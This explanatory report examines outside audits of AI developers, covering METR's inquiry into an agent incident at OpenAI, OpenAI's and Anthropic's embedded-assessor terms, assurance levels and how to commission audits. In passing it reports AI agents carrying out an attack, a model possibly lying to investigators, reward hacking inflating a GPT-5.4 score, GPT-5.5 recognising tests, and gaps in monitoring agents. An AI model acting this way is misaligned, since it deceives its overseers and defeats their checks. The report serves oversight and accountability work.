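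An auditor who depends on data supplied by the audited company needs a way to check whether the data is complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could miss agents that used the message board without taking part in the attack. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. The results suggested that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other auditors could copy this check with little effort, but even if all 100 messages had matched a transcript, the rule of three would only exclude a gap larger than about 3%.

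The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access, even though Sol had taken part in the incident. METR reported that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and that the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Mother Jones later pointed to METR's reliance on AI agents and called the result "not exactly a complete study". The criticism is fair, but critics could make it because the investigators had been open about the problem, and a less candid report might have been better received.

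OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had over 100. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

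METR also disclosed that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, but an outsider cannot check how much those calls softened the report.

The inquiry did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI now cites the inquiry as part of its "years of work with third party evaluators". That is a fair description of the company's history with evaluators, but the inquiry is not outside confirmation that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

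The inquiry does not seem to have reduced other scrutiny. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the state might have sued without METR's report, but the report didn't persuade officials to leave the matter to outside assessors.

### The September pledges and the October dismissals

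In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company for a period with access to internal material. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. He said OpenAI's assessors would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published a more detailed account of what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for review and seven principles. One area was OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors were to examine whether the evidence held up and whether OpenAI's staff had followed the conditions in those arguments. The company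 would have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

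Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The three fired researchers said in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors. They did not say what the three had shared, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant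 breach of trust’*).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both may be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by sharing something an assessor needed. Either way, OpenAI's silence about the details leaves its staff unsure what they may safely tell an outsider.

### The terms OpenAI announced in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded assessments. It said the four organisations would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the terms in his analysis of the programme.

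| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, team of six | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Versions of the model saved during training, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Not stated |
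| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

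In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good results, and a run is one continuous stretch of training. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies, which is a strength. The programme also gives assessors material that outsiders with ordinary accounts cannot see. An auditor who can compare versions of a model saved during training may be able to tell when a fault first appeared.

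#### Who may talk to the assessors

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore can't discuss anything substantive with Apollo in confidence, and the October dismissals have given employees reason to worry about being seen trying.

The choice of interviewees can greatly affect whether an assessor learns about a fault. Suppose 100 employees work on a model and five of them know about a serious fault. If an assessor interviews 20 employees chosen at random, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the five is among them. If the company chooses the 20 and leaves out those five, the chance is zero. This could happen without bad intent, for example if a manager picks senior people because they know the official account best. Even with random selection,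 the chance of hearing about the fault is lower than 68%, because an employee who knows about it may not speak up.

#### What Apollo may publish

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo has evidence of its own. For example, Apollo could publish an engineer's remark that a monitoring system was switched off for a week if the system's records confirmed it. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

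This rule is defensible because employees can be wrong and a published rumour could do unfair damage, but it lets OpenAI decide whether to attest to facts that may embarrass it. If Apollo reports a refusal, readers should be more suspicious, but they may not know what OpenAI refused to confirm.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and may list questions it could not answer. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

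The right to describe these limits is probably the best part of the agreement. A pilot that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August had weaker terms. Their two researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs. The summary is therefore good evidence of the faults but much weaker evidence that OpenAI has fixed them.

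### METR's proposal as a yardstick

In October, METR published a proposal for assessing the risk that a developer could lose control of its AI systems. In the part on alignment, METR covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. A model that stops misbehaving in tests may have become safer, or it may only have learned to hide the behaviour. METR wrote that independent experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

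OpenAI's agreement with METR covers much less. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment in METR's proposal. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. A study of one training run could find serious faults in that run, but finding none would be poor evidence about OpenAI's other models or about how its agents behave in everyday work.

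Apollo's assessment partly fills this gap because it includes a claim that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would also help, but METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement and have not settled the scope, so it can't be counted yet.

Mowshowitz writes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be a more important omission. In September, OpenAI had asked outsiders to examine whether its staff followed the conditions in its safety cases. If he is right, the first phase falls short of both OpenAI's published plan and METR's.

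### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews can't fully replace these messages, because staff wrote them before they knew an assessor would ask.

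Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and the staff they may speak to. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of its scope or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which the article discloses, but readers can check most of the article's points against the published terms.

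Mowshowitz is more positive about the programme itself. He calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and says OpenAI deserves some credit because nobody forced it to act. But he concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Goodfire's role looks to him like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment.

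All three dismissed researchers see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

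OpenAI also has some reason for caution. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and a breach would be hard to undo. But the reply doesn't resolve the difference between the pledge and the terms. An employee doing comparable research wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. If OpenAI had described the first phase as four limited projects with selected access, its public claim would have matched the work and left much less to criticise.

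### The five engagements compared

| Engagement | Access and time | Question examined | OpenAI's control over the report | What it cannot show | Other scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Queries to early versions; time not stated | Can it acquire resources and copy itself? | Nondisclosure agreement | That the released model was safe | No known effect |
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | Documents, transcripts and a meeting; time not stated by METR | Was OpenAI's test method sound? | Approval required; one material edit | That publishing the weights was wise | No known effect |
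| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Queries, raw reasoning and a questionnaire; time not stated | How capable is the model? | Approval required | How OpenAI's internal models behave | No known effect |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers; six days | What did the agents do, and why? | Could redact non-public information | That OpenAI's repairs work | California later sued OpenAI |
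| Embedded assessments, November 2026 | Selected internal material; six weeks to four months where stated | Four separate safety questions | Varies; Apollo may disclose limits | That OpenAI keeps its safety commitments | Too early to tell |

Over these three and a half years, the assessors' access grew a great deal, and by more than their control over what they could publish. The main improvement in that control was that they could increasingly tell readers what restrictions they had worked under. In all five cases OpenAI chose the assessors, and it could have chosen none. It agreed to the November programme partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, so it now faces some political pressure to continue, but no legal penalty for stopping.

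The last column proves little in either direction, since officials rarely announce an investigation they decided not to begin.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, come much closer to Altman's description. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

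Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR had published its proposal only the day before, and the two sets of terms can be compared with it directly:

| What METR proposed | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
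| Access comparable to an employee's | Selected material for each project | Roughly the access of its risk assessment teams |
| Private interviews with staff | Approved contacts for Apollo; OpenAI involved in other conversations | Staff encouraged to talk as they would to colleagues |
| Study of internal incidents | Not part of METR's first project | METR may publish findings on incidents |
| Timely publication | Two reports from Apollo; no public results from Transluce on internal-only models | No prior approval needed |
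| Openness about limits and redactions | Apollo may explain their effect | METR may explain and dispute them |

Some limits remain. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as subjects that Anthropic may redact. The difference could matter if a change in architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because an assessor who knew of the change could at least warn readers that Anthropic had redacted something important.

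These terms also apply only to METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. Readers told that an "outside evaluator" reviewed Anthropic need to know which tier it belonged to. Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and decides when to promote them, which gives those in the lower tiers a reason to stay on good terms with it.

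There is decent evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and said it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use that METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

A large METR report published on 5 November shows how much redaction can still weaken an assessment. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence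 it considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

Given that warning, readers can give the report about as much weight as METR's opinion on a subject its staff had studied for 11 weeks, but they can't check its reasoning as they could with a published dataset. The finding is also a poor test of whether Anthropic will allow bad news to be published. Faster progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may well appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

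Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they were needed to protect commercially sensitive information and to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that the study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The heavy redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic has broken its October promises, but they do show how broadly it redacts when its agreement allows it to, so the new agreement's narrower redaction categories matter.

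The study also raised the question of whether Anthropic was complying with its own rules, the kind of check that Mowshowitz found missing at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes a comment from Ajeya Cotra of METR that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against that policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, readers will be able to hear both sides because METR can publish without approval, but the evidence that would settle the matter may be among the material Anthropic considers too sensitive to release.

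## How to commission an audit that supports the trust placed in it

Much of what weakened the assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic was in their terms, which the two sides had settled before the assessors saw any evidence. A regulator, buyer or board that commissions an audit has most influence at that stage, and should answer six questions in this order:

1. What claim will the auditor test?
2. How much assurance does that claim need?
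3. What access and how much time would provide it?
4. Who may publish, change or withhold the findings?
5. Which limits must appear beside the result?
6. What events will make the result expire?

If a commissioner plans an audit around the access a developer is willing to give, the audit will probably test what that access allows, which may not be what people need to know.

### State the claim

Suppose a hospital group wants to use a fictional chatbot, Tarn, to answer patients' questions about their medicines. An auditor can test the claim that Tarn 3.2 gives dangerous dosage advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to patients, because it specifies a version, a fault, a tolerable rate and a group of users. The claim that Tarn is safe can't be tested, because nobody has said what result would disprove it.

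OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to say whether the claim they are testing is about what a model can do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with other models. The type of claim affects the choice of harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A comparison needs the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for every model, but a test with a standard harness may not show what a model could do with a better one.

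A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs the most testing effort, because a weak test can miss the ability. In one set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound. A commissioner should therefore make sure the claim covers the effort and tools that a real attacker might have.

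### Choose how much assurance the claim needs

The commissioner next decides how confident a pass should make people. In the earlier example, the buyer began 70% confident and safe systems passed 95% of the time. Rearranging that calculation gives the detection power *d* that an audit needs if a pass is to bring the buyer to a target confidence *t*:

*d* = 1 − (0.70 × 0.95 × (1 − *t*)) / (0.30 × *t*)

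| Confidence wanted after a pass | Detection power needed |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 45% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 99% | 98% |

The best tool in the *AuditBench* experiments found planted behaviours 58% of the time. An audit that did no better could not make this buyer 95% sure that a model has no hidden behaviour of that kind, so the buyer would have to find other evidence or limit what the system is allowed to do.

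Commissioners rarely know an audit's detection power in advance, so they need a rougher scale. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies. The level describes how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors focus on one system. They query several versions of it, see the model's written reasoning and output probabilities, and can switch its filters on and off. They also read some internal documents and interview key staff, but largely accept the company's formal statements without checking them. Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It can miss abilities that take skill to draw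 out, and it offers no protection against deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get grey-box access to the company's key systems, samples of its training and testing logs, and records of past incidents. They rerun some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they audited is the one in use. This can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but the findings are reliable only if the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors.

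At AAL-3 (high assurance), auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any system, process or decision. They monitor training and deployment continuously, and someone other than the audited company has to pay them. They should be able to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. But compromised monitoring or collusion could still defeat the audit, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

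AAL-4, very high assurance, must hold up even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, cryptographic records show what the company's computers ran, and inspectors destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty and suggest that an AI agreement between the US and China might need it. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

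| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | When auditors could reach it, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

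Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depend on large investments beginning soon. The estimate for AAL-2 looks roughly right. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic had some of AAL-2's features, including internal data and staff interviews, but heavy redactions left the public with less than AAL-2 is supposed to provide.

The paper that proposes the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of its contributors work for evaluators that would gain business if companies followed these recommendations. The levels have no measured detection rates, so the scale ranks methods by how thorough they look.

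### Work out the access and time

A test through an ordinary customer account falls short even of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1's access as black-box, but it typically includes output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would call grey-box, as well as internal documents and filters that the auditor can switch off. They also concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. A purely black-box test supports a conclusion about how one version answers one kind of question. For some claims that is enough, as a few examples for Tarn show:

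| Claim | Evidence it needs | Nearest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarn gives dangerous dosage advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers | About 3,000 clean answers to randomly chosen patient questions | Below AAL-1 |
| Tarn's model won't explain how to poison someone, even without its filter | Attacks on several versions with the filter off | AAL-1 |
| The developer ran its safety tests as it described | Logs, interviews and a rerun of some tests | AAL-2 |
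| The developer has no large, undisclosed training runs | Complete computing records and continuous monitoring | AAL-3 |

If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check an answer, 3,000 answers take 150 hours, or 20 working days. A commissioner who has only five days could pay for more pharmacists or test a less demanding claim. The commissioner should not keep the same claim and check 750 answers, because finding no errors would then show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 250.

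#### Giving deeper access safely

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce that risk, and Brundage and colleagues add examples from other industries.

| Method | How it works | Security risk | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research interface | Auditors run analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Some results could let an auditor reconstruct part of the model | A flexible and secure interface still needs research |
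| Secure room | Auditors work at the developer's offices, with full access | Auditors can still remember or pass on what they saw | Travel, supervision and office space |
| Legal duties | Contracts and laws punish auditors who leak secrets | They deter leaks but can't undo one | Negotiation, and the risk that broad secrecy terms silence the auditor |

Through a research interface, the developer can give auditors a mock model and mock data to write their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real ones. This avoids exposing the real model while the auditors prepare. The auditors and developer also need someone to settle disputes over particular requests, because a harmless-looking analysis can sometimes reveal a model's weights.

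Auditors can use a secure room for work they can't do through an interface. Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies planning a merger use "clean teams" whose members may see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would matter.

Legal duties should accompany either method. They may work less well on auditors than on the developer's own staff, who could lose their careers at the company. But Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

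An audit should protect both the developer's model and the auditor's tests. An auditor's private questions lose their value if the developer can watch the tests or train a model on them. PySyft, a software framework from OpenMined, is designed to protect the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer by running both in a sealed area of a chip. Brundage and colleagues report trials of it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

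#### Are deep audits worth the trouble?

Developers can object that deep audits take too long and cost too much, and that the tools for reading a model's internals are immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said in a 2025 report that fully repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and may be impossible where the company can't safely share its methods or infrastructure.

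Whether a deeper audit is worth its price depends on what a missed fault would cost. Suppose a $400,000 audit catches 20% of serious faults and a $1 million audit catches 50%. If there is a 30% chance that the system has such a fault, the deeper audit raises the chance of finding one from 6% to 15%. The extra $600,000 is worth paying if a missed fault would cost more than about $6.7 million. A frontier developer could easily face losses of that size. A hospital group buying a small chatbot might not, and could reasonably choose the cheaper audit or split the cost of the deeper one with other hospitals.

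The objection about interpretability is correct, since black-box tools did better in the broadest experiments with planted faults. But much of the benefit of deeper access comes from work that doesn't require understanding a model's internal workings, such as reading test logs, interviewing engineers, switching off a filter or fine-tuning the model. A commissioner with a limited budget should probably pay for this work before interpretability research.

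Speed is the hardest problem to solve, because a developer may replace a model before a months-long audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year and running shorter reviews at each release. This keeps most of the work useful, but someone who has to decide next month still can't get AAL-3 assurance in time.

### Fix publication rights before work begins

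A developer will agree to publication more readily before anyone knows the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the developer correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to draft conclusions at set points, with its responses on record. An arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes. If the developer refused access without good reason, the auditor would treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors may do.

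The contract should also cover summaries of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary together with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Under such a clause, HireVue would have needed ORCAA's agreement before announcing a conclusion about its assessments in general.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what the auditor may be unable to say. They also want auditors to report dangerous faults that the developer repaired during the audit. A financial auditor who catches a company lying reports it even if the company corrects the figure, because its other figures may be false too. Similarly, a developer that repairs only what the auditor finds has not shown that it can find faults itself.

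This could discourage developers from agreeing to voluntary audits, but reporting the fault and the repair together would do them less damage without hiding the fault. For security weaknesses, the contract can also allow a short delay while the developer makes the repair.

### Publish the limits with the result

Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its assurance level, what the auditors left out and why, and any reservations about the conclusion. A commissioner can also require a short disclosure that a busy reader will see first. For a black-box audit of Tarn, it might read:

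> We tested Tarn 3.2 through an ordinary customer account and saw only its answers. Over 20 working days, we asked it 3,000 questions chosen at random from the hospital group's patient messages, all in English. A pharmacist checked every answer. The hospital group chose us, and Tarn's developer paid us a fixed fee in advance. The developer could correct factual errors in this report but could not block publication or change our conclusions. We did not test other languages, long conversations, deliberate misuse or hidden triggers, and we could not verify that patients get the version we tested. We found no dangerous dosage advice. We are 95% confident that Tarn 3.2 gives such advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to questions like these.

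The developer's press release might say instead: "Independent experts have confirmed that Tarn is safe for patients."

A nurse who read only the press release might let Tarn advise a Polish-speaking patient on whether two medicines are safe together. The auditors didn't test Tarn in Polish or on advice about combining medicines. The press release also gives no version number, so the developer could keep using the release after replacing the model.

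An honest claim can be almost as short: "Outside testers found no dangerous dosage advice in Tarn 3.2's answers to 3,000 patient questions in English." The full disclosure is still better, because readers also learn who paid and what the testers couldn't see. Even the full disclosure's conclusion is right only if the pharmacist recognised every dangerous answer.

### Decide when the result expires

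An audit result can become misleading within days if the developer changes the system. Brundage and colleagues would have each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and say which changes require a new review. For Tarn, the hospital group could make the result expire if:

- the developer replaces or retrains the model
- someone changes its filter or standing instructions
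- Tarn gains a new tool, such as access to patients' records
- the hospital group offers it in another language or to a new group of patients
- Tarn causes a serious incident
- twelve months pass.

The contract should require the developer to report these changes and to stop advertising the result once it has expired.

There is no agreed rule for how large a change has to be before a system needs a new audit. If every small update invalidated the audit, the hospital group might never have a valid one. A quick retest can deal with small updates. If a change made Tarn give dangerous advice in 1% of answers, 300 random questions would have a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer, but only a 26% chance if the rate were 0.1%. A clean retest therefore can't replace the full audit, and the disclosure should include whether the current version has had a full audit or only a retest.

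### Who should write the rules

A commissioner has to negotiate most of these terms because there is no widely accepted standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on auditing AI systems as a whole, including how their components work together. Over half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review concluded that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

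Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would update its guidance as systems change, as the board that sets US accounting standards advises on new accounting questions. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people harmed by AI systems, would take part. Audits under its standards would cover a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished models.

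Manheim, Martin and colleagues think that fixed standards can do harm because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. In a 2024 preprint, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, they went further and called creating auditing standards "actively harmful". In the published version, they say only that current approaches can be actively harmful.

#### Why they distrust industry standards

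Manheim and colleagues compare a company that sets the standards for its own audit to a business that writes its own accounting rules. Developers compete to release models quickly, so they benefit from standards that are easy to meet. They can also use voluntary schemes to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. Manheim and colleagues accuse OpenAI's network of outside testers of undermining independent testing and warn that the Frontier Model Forum could let the industry keep control of its own standards.

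Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, similarly complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. These arguments show that developers have a motive to write weak standards, but whether a particular standard is weak depends on what it says.

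#### What the industry offers

OpenAI's playbook is better than this criticism suggests. It asks evaluators to report the exact system they tested, the harness, the budget, and how they looked for problems that could distort the score. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 had one such problem. It at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Apollo Research found another when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had identified the task as a test.

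The playbook sets no rules on who chooses the auditor, who pays, or who may block publication, the terms on which OpenAI's interests differ most from the public's. It also allows companies to withhold details for security or confidentiality. OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' abilities to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible because customers use Codex, and testing through a bare interface could understate what a model can do. Evaluators still need to be free to choose their other methods.

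Developers also have a fair argument for helping to write standards. The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams know their systems deeply, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that technical standards don't yet exist. Rules written without developers' expertise could require tests that measure nothing useful. This justifies giving developers seats on a standards board, but not control of it. The shortage of assessors is a poor reason to keep contract terms secret, since publishing them takes no technical skill.

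#### What a board could and could not fix

A board could adopt the playbook's technical checklist and add rules on payment, access and publication. But Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding, structure and powers for others to settle, and they admit that the board would not by itself prevent industry from capturing regulation. Brundage and colleagues would require final government approval of a similar body's standards and let that body revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would make its rules much harder to ignore.

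A board can also write poor standards. ASB 018, produced by a professional standards board, was worded so loosely that forensic laboratories could comply without fully testing their software. Manheim and colleagues prefer broad principles to detailed rules because principles adapt more easily, but they accept that some rules are necessary. ASB 018 suggests that these should include a few fixed requirements, such as disclosure of every exclusion. Minimum rules also have a drawback. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that New York City's hiring law gives auditors an incentive to be only as independent as the law requires.

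Public bodies have begun to produce their own guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for outside evaluators. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, published guidance for those who audit how companies govern AI, to guard against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also certifies companies, so it has a commercial interest in this market. The US standards agency NIST has outlined a general standard for testing AI, but does not expect the draft to prescribe particular methods.

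Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that governments should require professional audits under standards they oversee. That would help members of the public, who have no contract with the developer and can't negotiate their own terms. A hospital group can already attach the playbook's checklist to its purchase contract, add its own clauses on payment, publication and expiry, and refuse to buy if the developer won't sign.
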